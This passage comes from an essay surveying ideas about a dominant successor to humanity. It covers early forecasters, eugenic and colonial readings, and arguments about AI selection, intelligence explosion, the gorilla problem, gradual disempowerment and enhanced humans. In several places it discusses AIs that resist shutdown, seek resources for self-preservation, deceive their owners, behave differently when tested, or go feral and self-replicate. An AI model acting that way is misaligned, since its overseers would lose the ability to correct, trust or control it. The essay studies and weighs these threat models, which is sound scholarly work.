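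Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was blunter. In *March of the Machines: Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World* (1997), he argued that profit would drive automation and that arms races would push armies to give robots more independence. Among machines able to modify themselves, he thought, those that developed a "will to survive" would be the hardest to switch off. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. No robot of 2002 could do what a cat does. The deadline for the second prediction is 2047. John Durant, who reviewed the book, asked why Warwick carried on with his research if he believed his own thesis. Two Russian reviewers answered Warwick that machines are "man-made human organs", the same reply that Butler had the rival author make in *Erewhon*.

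In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that intelligent robots were much nearer than he had supposed, and he thought computing power might make them possible by 2030. He also feared engineered organisms and microscopic machines because, like robots, they might copy themselves beyond anyone's control. Joy suspected that his own work had contributed to the danger, and he asked scientists to give up the most hazardous lines of research.

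Turing allowed a thousand years, whereas the four later writers all placed the event within a few decades. The dates that have passed show that scientists are bad at timing such events, but they don't show that the events won't happen. Haldane gave an example of the opposite error, dating an event too late. In 1902 H. G. Wells expected ridicule for predicting that aeroplanes would be of practical use in war by 1950.

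The seven forecasters also did not all reach their views independently. Haldane and Turing had read Butler, Bernal was answering Haldane, and Joy drew on Moravec and Kurzweil. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on where the shared idea came from.

### Darwin and the factory

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, traced the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve from the 1860s to the 1950s. They found that it combined the sight of machines making machines, which Benjamin Disraeli described with awe in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), with the theory of natural selection. Writers had put the two together within a few years of the *Origin of Species*.

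Some of Butler's contemporaries had similar ideas. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a learning machine made of wheels and bands. He said it might build others like itself, with small accidental differences, and natural selection would then act on its descendants. Marshall was modelling the mind and predicted no takeover. George Eliot did consider the consequences for humans, in a chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), whose narrator says such ideas "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs". Butler suspected her of copying him, but Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated.

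The most common theme in Taylor and Dorin's sources is the fear that machines will displace humans as the dominant intelligence. Most of the writers thought machines were bound to become more intelligent, but several, including Butler, also imagined humans and machines cooperating. Only Čapek considered at any length whether people might control how their successors reproduce. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that they searched mainly in English and that young white men wrote most of what they found.

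### How extinction became thinkable

The historian Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, starts earlier and asks how people came to believe that humanity could disappear. Christians had long expected the world to end, but in a divine judgement that would complete the moral order. Many educated Europeans also accepted the principle of plenitude, which holds that everything that can exist does exist. If so, species either could not die out or would eventually reappear.

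In Moynihan's account, three sciences undermined this confidence during and after the Enlightenment. Geology showed that the Earth had a catastrophic past. Demography treated humanity as one biological population among others, and therefore one that could die out. Probability theory gave people a way to reason about remote dangers that nobody had experienced. Meanwhile, philosophers separated facts from values. If the universe has no built-in moral purpose, reason and value last only as long as there are beings to uphold them, so extinction would be an irreparable loss.

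The dates fit this account. Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, and by then the anatomist Georges Cuvier was arguing from fossils that whole species had vanished. Twenty years later, Victor Frankenstein worries about the existence of the human species. But the account explains the fear of extinction better than the fear of being replaced. A geologist could believe that humans might die out without supposing that anything would take their place. Darwin's theory mattered more to the fear of replacement, because it made replacement the ordinary way in which species come and go.

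### Eugenics and the word "race"

Tyler Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, reviewed Moynihan's longer history, *X-Risk*, and complained that the word "eugenics" never appears in its 424 pages. Eugenics was the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. Harper argues that modern worry about extinction developed within that movement. Darwin had made extinction "boring", the result of small changes over a very long time, which people could therefore foresee and plan against. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton then offered a plan, and by 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby was declaring that "eugenics is going to save the world".

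After the First World War, this hope came with alarm about decay. Harper quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who asked in 1926 whether eugenics could prevent the decay of civilisations, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who warned ten years later that humanity would "gradually destroy itself" without it. He also cites C. J. Bond, a doctor who compared the poor to "parasitic cancer cells" in a 1928 lecture. Harper doesn't call present-day researchers villains, and he notes that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazis.

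Harper misattributes a line from *Daedalus* when he quotes it as saying that ectogenesis saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Haldane gives that sentence to his fictional stupid undergraduate. In his own voice, Haldane mocked the eugenic official as a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer", and a socialist reviewer in 1925, in the World Socialist Movement's *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, thought he had given the eugenist "short shrift". But Haldane also expected that "the ends proposed by the eugenist" would be reached by other means, and looked forward to changing national character by selective breeding. Harper's broader point survives because Haldane kept much of the eugenics movement's aim while rejecting its methods.

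Vocabulary is a less reliable clue, because in the nineteenth century "race" could mean a family line, a nation or the whole species. When Butler wrote that "we shall find ourselves the inferior race", he meant all of humanity compared with machines. Eugenicists used the word for humanity and for groups within it, sometimes in the same argument. Bond hoped that wealthier parents would have more children to secure "race survival", and also recommended that people welcome "the extinction of the degenerate race", by which he meant the poor. A reader could pass from one sense to the other without noticing, and so come to see a neighbour's large family as a threat to the species. Haldane's undergraduate says that the early eugenists wanted "a race of super-men", and seventy years later Warwick's subtitle still referred to a "race" of robots. Historians can't infer from this common vocabulary that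 the writers shared a fear without establishing whom each of them was afraid of.

### Colonialism turned back on the colonisers

Some literary critics propose a related origin in empire, reading the successor as a coloniser who does to Europeans what Europeans had done to others. Stephen Arata called this "reverse colonization" in a 1990 essay on *Dracula*. Wells all but invites the reading in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), whose narrator asks readers to remember the Tasmanians before they condemn the Martians. Later forecasts also fit the pattern. For example, the "extinctionist" future described in The New Atlantis leaves a few humans in "zoo-like or reservation settings", as settlers had done with conquered peoples.

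Butler's circumstances suggest a link to empire. He published his letter in a settler colony a month before British troops invaded the Waikato region to break Māori independence, when many settlers expected the Māori to die out. But he lived on New Zealand's other main island, and his letter compares conquered humanity to horses and dogs without mentioning the Māori, whose land the settlers were taking. Bernal did have empire in mind. He observed that the West "most clearly dominates the world", but he used this example as evidence against a permanent division of humanity, because eastern countries were rapidly catching up.

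### Testing the explanations

None of these histories can settle whether a successor will come. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but scientists of every political opinion use his statistical methods because they work. Moynihan presents the history as lending legitimacy to present efforts to protect the long-term future, but an idea from the Enlightenment can be as mistaken as one from Galton.

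A belief's origins matter in a limited way. If people hold a belief mainly because their teachers held it, and the teachers had bad reasons, the belief needs new support. Readers can also learn from a history of eugenics which errors to look for, such as treating the interests of one class as the interests of the species.

The accounts compete less than they seem to because they explain different fears. The eugenicists Harper quotes feared that people they considered inferior were having too many children. They wanted a superior successor and meant to breed one. Eugenics therefore explains a fear of decline and much of the hope for improved humans, but not why anyone would fear a being better than themselves. Butler, drawing on machinery and Darwin, had expressed that fear in 1863, two years before Galton's first articles on inherited talent.

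The successor Bernal imagined owes more to socialist planning than to worry about birth rates. According to Verso Books' *Red Scientist*, he wrote his book before and while he was becoming a Marxist. He imagined humanity splitting according to scientific training, with recruits from every class, and he expected the split to go furthest in a Soviet state, where scientific institutions would gradually become the government. He dismissed the eugenists as people who might perfect the existing species but would never alter it.

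Historians could test the accounts further, since they lead to different expectations. If Moynihan is right, no secular forecasts of permanent human extinction should predate the new sciences, and the first ones should come from people who had read geology or demography. If Harper is right, anxiety about extinction should have risen and fallen with alarm about birth rates, and the same people should have voiced both. Citations of a source, including any in private letters and drafts, would be stronger evidence of influence than resemblances between published books. By that standard, Butler clearly influenced Haldane and Turing, but Galton's influence on Turing's talk is a guess.

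Comparing countries could test the colonial reading, which implies that the fear should be strongest where people had an empire to feel guilty about, and weaker or different elsewhere. Čapek is hard to fit to this pattern. He came from a nation that had never held overseas colonies and had only just left the Habsburg empire, and his robots resemble factory hands and serfs more than colonised peoples. One play isn't enough to settle the question, and neither are Taylor and Dorin's mostly English sources. Settling it would require a similar search of Czech, Russian, Japanese and Indian writing from the same decades.

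## Theory: why technological progress might produce a dominant successor

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed four main arguments that technological progress could produce a dominant successor. Each proposes how humans might go from depending on machines to living under their rule, a step Butler left unexplained.

Numbered premises make each argument easier to test. Theory can establish whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but finding out whether the premises are true requires evidence about actual machines, firms and governments.

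### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies Darwin's theory to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which released its statement on extinction two months later. His argument comes down to four premises:

1. AI agents differ from one another, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others.
2. In any such population, traits that help their bearers spread become more common.
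3. Among AI agents, gaining resources and influence at human expense helps an agent spread.
4. Humans will not coordinate well enough to stop the process.

It follows that the most influential AIs will tend to be those that gain at human expense.

The three conditions in the first premise come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and none of them requires genes. Hendrycks finds them in the history of web browsers. Browsers differed, each version kept much of the last one's code, and users switched to the ones they preferred, so Chrome spread while Internet Explorer fell out of use. AI agents also meet the conditions. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the datasets and designs that worked before.

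For the second premise Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies or imitations each member of the population leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change between a parent and its copies. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for every population and the premise is secure. For the same reason, it doesn't predict which traits will spread among AIs. Meeting Lewontin's conditions also doesn't make a population dangerous, since web browsers met all of them and never threatened their users.

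The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Hendrycks supports it with a story in which a careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so other companies copy it. Suppose one agent in a hundred works under the looser rule, and companies copy such agents 10 per cent more often than the others in each generation. They will make up half the population after about 48 generations, or less than a year at one generation a week. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the looser rule could easily be a handicap if courts punished companies for what their agents did.

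Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of humans, with or without intent. An AI that does a job and leaves a person unemployed will often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. In this sense, selfish AIs are very likely, and some may exist already. Hendrycks also expects AIs to deceive their owners and resist shutdown, which is a much stronger claim.

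Bostrom had made a related argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He worried that beings who put everything into work and copying themselves would outcompete those who spent time on play, art or friendship, and that the winners might not even be conscious. He thought only a world order able to act as a single agent could reliably prevent this.

Hendrycks's and Bostrom's arguments require only that certain traits are advantageous in a certain environment. Critics sometimes reply that evolution has no direction, so machines can't be its next stage. They are right about evolution, but neither argument depends on it having a direction. The reply does count against the assumption that selection must produce ever greater intelligence. In Tierra, for example, a digital world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, parasites flourished, including short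 programs that used other programs' copying instructions.

### Twenty years to half the world

Differences in growth rates can shift power quickly even if nobody fights. Suppose successors start with 1 per cent of the world's resources and increase their holdings by 30 per cent a year, while humans start with 99 per cent and increase theirs by 3 per cent. The ratio of successor to human holdings starts at 1/99 and grows each year by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The holdings are equal after ln(99)/ln(1.30/1.03) years, which is about 20.

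| Year | Human holdings | Successor holdings | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 0.9% |

Humans grow richer throughout, and after forty years they have more than three times what they began with, but they hold less than a hundredth of the total. If resources bring power over decisions, the successors become dominant. The number of humans does not fall in this calculation, so replacement requires a further assumption, either that both sides need the same scarce resource or that the successors use their power against humans.

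Land could be such a resource, because its quantity is fixed. If it goes to bidders in proportion to their wealth, the last column of the table also shows the human share of land. Humans would have about half after twenty years and less than 1 per cent after forty, even though their wealth had risen every year. Whether that left enough to live on would depend on how much food the land could produce, and on whether laws kept some land off the market.

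In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock doubts that humans and machines would compete at all. He says that humans live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface, whereas machines do best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. This may be true of a mature machine civilisation, but in the first twenty years the power stations, mines and chip factories would all be on Earth.

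The twenty-year figure also depends heavily on the growth rates. At 10 per cent a year, successors would need about 70 years to reach half. The starting share matters much less, since starting with a tenth as much would delay reaching half by only ten years. No large economy has grown by 30 per cent a year for two decades, but one whose workers can be copied as fast as factories make chips might. The calculation also assumes that the successors own what they hold. Firms, governments and private individuals own today's AI systems, and as long as they decide which ones to copy, they have some influence over what kind of successor could grow.

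### Dogs, wolves and the domestication objection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AIs evolve but compare the process to animal breeding. Natural selection produced wolves, and people then turned them into dogs by keeping and breeding the animals they could live with. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent with foresight directs it. Developers, customers and regulators want docile and obedient AIs, so even ruthless competition between companies may not favour selfish ones.

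Breeding can act on both terms of the Price equation, selection and transmission. If buyers prefer obedient systems, disobedient ones leave fewer copies. Developers who retrain a misbehaving model change the trait between one generation and the next. Enough pressure of either kind makes harmful traits rarer, even though all of Lewontin's conditions still hold.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could pose a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They call this "going feral". *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* contains the stronger claim that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. This condition is too strict. Wheat has spread over much of the planet because farmers sow it, and an AI could likewise spread because companies kept installing it.

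The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the line between tame and feral is easier to cross. Their *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. AI evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model might predict which function it needed to survive, then find and add the code for it, whereas an animal lineage has to wait for a lucky mutation.

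Müller and his co-authors object that the comparison with dogs depends on central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Users, hobbyists and criminals then select for whatever they like, including engagement and the ability to evade filters. Breeders selected sheep for wool and maize for its cobs, traits that didn't help either escape. Developers are selecting AIs for cognitive ability, which narrows the advantage that lets humans stay in charge.

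In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people with no common plan is still breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced the old crop varieties. A criminal who trains a model to steal is likewise breeding it for theft, and the resulting harm comes from human intentions. He adds that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Boudry also counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding. In this experimental system, which Müller and colleagues consider a step towards an ecosystem, coding agents rewrite themselves and leave offspring according to how well they do on coding tests that humans chose.

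The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by outward behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also expect a trade-off between how useful a system is and how well people can control it. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way, and produced good dogs for millennia without knowing genetics.

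His reply is historically correct, but it ignores the consequences of a mistake. A breeder whose dog bites someone loses that dog and perhaps its litter, and the next breeder learns from it. Breeding is safe when errors are small and the breeder survives them. The worry about AI concerns large errors that people would not survive, and dog breeding provides no evidence about those. A capable AI might also learn what its developers are testing for and behave accordingly, which dogs cannot do.

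Scholars also disagree about what would happen if some AIs did go feral. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to eradicate them with antibiotics, because anything short of complete success leaves the most resistant strains. Boudry accepts this and endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race in which tame AIs hunt wild ones, much like the decades-long contest between antivirus software and computer viruses. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but concedes that humans helped wipe out many large animals. In a warning published by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry says that such AIs "will replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act.

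Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody has said how to measure which side of the line a system is on. Without such a measure, Boudry and his opponents can classify the same experiment differently, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Selection might also act on humans and AIs together. Over the history of life, separate cells evolved into bodies and solitary insects into colonies. Biologists including Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, have asked whether people and their machines could fuse into a new unit in the same way. In heise online's *Research*, the biologist Michael Hochberg calls such a change "neither unusual nor necessarily threatening", although the parts often lose some autonomy in transitions of this kind. Humans would then be part of the successor, and how reassuring that is depends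 on how much control they would have over it.

The domestication objection works better against the idea that market competition alone will breed rebellious machines than against the possibility that obedient ones will displace people. A perfectly obedient AI that makes its owner's company grow also takes work and influence away from other people, and if every company has one, humans may end up deciding very little. The objection also assumes that humans do the breeding, which would no longer be true if AIs took over the design of the next generation.

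### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, considered machines that design machines in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
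3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. Improvements will not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

Machine intelligence would then far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow. His conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which he took for granted.

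In a simple model, the pace of self-improvement depends on how strongly a machine's ability feeds back into further progress. Let I be the machine's ability at design, and suppose it improves at the rate dI/dt = cIʳ, where c is a constant and r measures the strength of the feedback. Suppose also that the first doubling takes a year. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year, which is fast but steady. If r is 0, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four, and there is no explosion. Real machines can't become infinitely able, so r can't stay at 2 forever, but it could do so for ten doublings, enough to increase ability about a thousandfold.

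Nobody can derive r from first principles. Easy discoveries tend to come first, which lowers r, and experiments take time and chips however clever the experimenter is, which lowers it further. But machines that improve chip design or run experiments more efficiently would relax some of those limits. Developers now publish estimates of how much AI research their own systems carry out, but these measure research effort rather than the resulting progress, which is the subject of Good's fourth premise.

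An explosion in design ability would also not by itself make a machine dominant. Good called the machine the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sixty years later, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues for building AI to serve people, but says that no developer or safety researcher its author has met can give a reassuring answer on how to guarantee safety.

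The speed of improvement also matters to the argument about feral machines. Boudry concedes that a feral machine could threaten human existence if it improved fast enough to win before anyone could respond. He finds this implausible because neither side wins for good in most evolutionary arms races. But hosts and parasites adapt to each other at roughly comparable speeds, and in an intelligence explosion one side might not keep up. The outcome would depend on how far ahead the leading system got before its rivals, including AIs loyal to humans, caught up.

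### Gorillas and the second species

Gorillas are stronger than people, yet whether they survive depends mostly on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses them in *Human Compatible* (2019) to ask whether humans could keep their autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem. Richard Ngo turned the comparison into what he called the second species argument in "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed it in his work on AIs that seek power. In outline:

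1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. Agents of that kind would be able to take control from humans.

The AIs would then decide humanity's future, as humans now decide the gorillas'.

The gorilla analogy rests on one case, and an important difference is that gorillas did not design humans, train them or choose which ones to keep. Individual intelligence also explains only part of human power. A lone person in a forest is not obviously a match for a gorilla, and people came to dominate by cooperating in large numbers and passing on what they learned. That doesn't make AIs safer, because they can share what they learn by copying it. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with only animal intelligence if they were numerous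 and worked together as ants and wasps do.

A successor could dominate humans even if its goals did not conflict with theirs. Few people want to harm gorillas, and many give money to protect them, but the gorillas still have no say in what happens to them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *AI & Society* that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master, and that concern for freedom is therefore a strong reason to halt research that might create one. On this view, the difference in power would determine whether humans were dominated, while conflict would determine how badly they fared.

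Boudry disputes the premise that AIs will be agents with goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes two meanings of "goals". Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to a self they struggle to preserve, while programmed systems have narrow, task-dependent targets and no stake in their own future. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects a superintelligence to "sit there waiting for some input from us". Boudry thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

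The usual answer is instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has resources, so a capable planner might pursue both without having any drive for them. Russell's slogan is that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. This reasoning shows that self-preservation would be useful to such a system, but not that a given system would act on it, since developers might train a machine to prefer stopping when asked.

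Boudry's example of chess computers doesn't settle the matter either. A chess program has no information about anything outside the board, so its plans can't take an off switch into account. A system told to run a company for a year would have many plans that could. Boudry also omits imitation as a third possible source of dangerous behaviour, although he describes it himself. Language models learn from human writing and can reproduce the conduct of people who lie and scheme. He calls the result only the appearance of deception, because the model gains nothing by it. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. Deception learned by imitation can still do real harm.

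Imitation can lead an AI to behave badly, but it doesn't make that behaviour persistent. The AIs in Ngo's premise keep pursuing their goals over long periods and against resistance, and we can't tell from theory whether training will produce such agents. Boudry, drawing on the engineer Eric Drexler, points out that many current systems are loose collections of models that developers run for one task and then stop, so nothing lasts long enough to have an ambition. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that people who build AIs routinely talk about the systems' motivations because this helps them predict the systems' behaviour. Boudry's description could be right for some products and the AI Futures Project's for others.

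A machine could also gain power without seeking it. Stock imagines a superintelligence that spends a century making itself useful, until it runs the transport, power and food supplies and nobody remembers how to farm. He estimates that if it then turned itself off, 95 per cent of people would die within months. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but in his story the machine has power over humanity long before it shuts down, because people have come to depend on its services to survive.

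### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build their argument on dependence of this kind. They need no sudden jump in ability and no AI that seeks power. Condensed from six claims to four, their premises are:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and buying, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
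2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to make the substitution, and those that hold back will lose out.
4. As the need for people shrinks, so will their ability to steer, and failures in one system will make the others worse.

Humans would then lose control over their future, perhaps for good.

The first premise contains the most original part of the argument. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. People can buy what they want largely because others will pay for their work. States have had similar reasons to look after their citizens, because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The historian Charles Tilly traced much of the growth of responsive government to that need. Even harmful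 ideologies were limited, because a belief that destroyed its holders tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that these protections are easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without them.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. This time there may be no tasks left for people to move to. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions will be slower than firms that don't. Companies and students will expect automation and stop investing in human skills, which will make automation come sooner. In a simple model that the paper adapts from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

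Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, which correspond to two readings of the growth example. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable while their share of economic influence approaches zero. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to afford necessities despite the world's apparent wealth. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart of the same path, from widespread use of AI through the loss of paid work to people being unable to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is dominance by a successor if AIs rather than a few humans end up making the decisions, while absolute disempowerment could end in humans being replaced.

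One objection is that humans may own the machines' output. Someone with shares in a robot factory can earn money from it without working there. If humans in the growth example kept a quarter of the fast-growing machine sector and reinvested their returns, their share of all wealth would settle at about 25 per cent instead of falling towards zero, and they would be enormously rich. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that prosperity would give people control, because owners might not be able to follow what their companies were doing.

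Oil states offer a partial test of the argument. The Gulf monarchies live largely on oil and support their citizens generously, so a government can provide for people whose labour it hardly needs. Most also allow those citizens little political power, which fits the argument. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. All of these states still rely on human police, soldiers and officials, so none shows what would happen if a government no longer needed even these workers.

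*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption while humans lose their place. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power grids, investors and political stability. If most people lost their incomes, falling demand, revolt or a change of government might cut off some of these. Such an interruption could save human control, or only delay its loss while doing great harm. It would be less likely if spending by machines had already replaced spending by human customers.

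People might also notice what is happening and refuse to go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the obvious defences are connected. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from automation will use their money to influence the state and public opinion, and that influence will bring them more money to spend the same way. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. This is a convincing account of the pressures, but it doesn't show that they must prevail. Governments already forbid many profitable things, and Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could thwart selection. Both arguments therefore depend on a prediction about politics that can't be derived from evolutionary theory and economics alone.

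The value of a share in a company also depends on whether courts and police are willing to enforce the owner's claim. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and uses machines to keep order has less reason to respect the claims of citizens it doesn't need. As long as the people in that government still give the orders, most of humanity would be ruled by other humans, not by a successor. A dominant successor would arise this way only if the officials also came to depend on machine advice that they could neither check nor safely ignore.

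## Enhanced humans: philosophy and genetics on a ruling caste

Enhanced people would each take about twenty years to grow up, while machines could multiply as fast as factories made chips. The fear that enhanced people will rule everyone else, or become a separate species, therefore depends more on inheritance and money than on speed. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, gave this fear its best-known modern form in *Remaking Eden* (1997).

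### The GenRich and the Naturals

Silver argued that parents would buy genetic advantages for their children for the same reason they pay for good schools, and that no law would stop clinics from selling them. He imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry genes their ancestors bought, and they run the economy, the media and the sciences. The "Naturals" do low-paid work. The two classes gradually stop marrying each other and eventually can no longer have children together. *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), from GM Watch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, describes the GenRich as "a genetic aristocracy".

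As with Butler's machines, nobody in this story sets out to create a successor. Each couple makes a choice most parents would understand, and together those choices produce the division.

Silver's story contains two forecasts. The first is that a caste will form, meaning a class that people are born into and marry within. The second is that the caste will become a species. Philosophers who discussed the story often treated these as a single danger, although the second requires far more biological change.

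### Equal rights and a common nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried mainly about what enhancement would do to equality before the law. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that liberal democracies grant everyone equal rights because they assume that all humans share some essential quality, which he called "Factor X". He thought it came from the whole combination of human traits rather than from any single one, such as reason or language. If engineers changed parts of that combination in some people but not in others, humans might no longer share a common nature on which to base equal rights.

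In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) turned a similar thought into a proposal for international law, under which governments would treat human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as "crimes against humanity of a unique sort". They argued that changing the species could remove the foundation of the human rights that slavery and genocide violate. They also thought that only a body representing the whole world, not any scientist or company, had the authority to make such a decision for everybody.

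They predict that otherwise posthumans would probably see ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people might foresee this and strike first, so on this view even peaceful posthumans would be at risk.

Annas and colleagues drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require governments to ban starting a pregnancy with an embryo that is cloned or has intentionally modified inheritable genes. They conceded that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but saw no such need in the near future. No government has adopted the convention. It also would not cover choosing among unmodified embryos, which companies now sell as a service, because this doesn't alter the embryos' genes.

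The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas observed in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that children can argue with their upbringing and eventually reject it, but can't do the same with a decision about their genes. A person who knew that somebody else had chosen her traits might find it harder to see her life as her own, or to regard whoever chose them as her equal. Habermas's fear is unusual because it is the enhanced child who is dominated, by parents who may have no special abilities.

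### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom thinks these writers exaggerate. He replies to Habermas that a child whose parents chose her genes is as free as one whose genes came from chance, and freer if the choice gave her better health or a wider range of talents. He recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and that the damage never appeared. This is good evidence that an unusual conception does not in itself cause harm, but weaker evidence about the effects of choosing a child's genes, because the parents of the first IVF children had not done so.

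In reply to Annas and colleagues, he points out that peaceful societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that their laws protect the weak without requiring equal ability. He also doubts that there would be two distinct groups, because parents would choose different changes and enhanced people would form a continuum that overlapped with everybody else. The tallest 90 per cent of the population do not join forces to enslave the shortest tenth, although in principle they could.

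Bostrom's comparison with height counts against the idea that a difference in ability is enough to start a war. But tall people don't live in separate neighbourhoods or marry only each other, and few think of themselves as a people. Groups that have enslaved others were usually separate in some of these ways, often without any difference in natural ability. This suggests asking whether enhanced people would form a group at all, which depends on society as much as on technology.

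Bostrom answers Fukuyama by saying that ordinary people need not lose dignity if posthumans gain it. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white peoples, and could extend it again. The history is accurate, but in each case people won recognition from others who were no more capable than they were. Fukuyama's concern is whether a more capable group would go on recognising a less capable one, and that has never been tested. Bostrom does make an exception for a being powerful enough to take over the planet alone, and says that anyone who meant to create one would first have to ensure that it had humane inclinations.

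### Is there a rank above "person"?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that enhanced people would not deserve more than others. If they did, inequality between the two groups would be just, and Fukuyama's worry would be more serious. Buchanan distinguished moral standing, which a being has if it counts in its own right, from moral status, which is how much it counts compared with others. A sheep and a person both have standing, but the person has higher status.

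Buchanan defined a person as a being that can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be accountable to them. These capacities work as a threshold. Some people reason much better than others, but nobody thinks that better reasoners have a stronger right not to be killed. Improving a person's reasoning would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He accepted that there might be a higher threshold that humans had failed to imagine, but thought the claim unconvincing until somebody described such a threshold.

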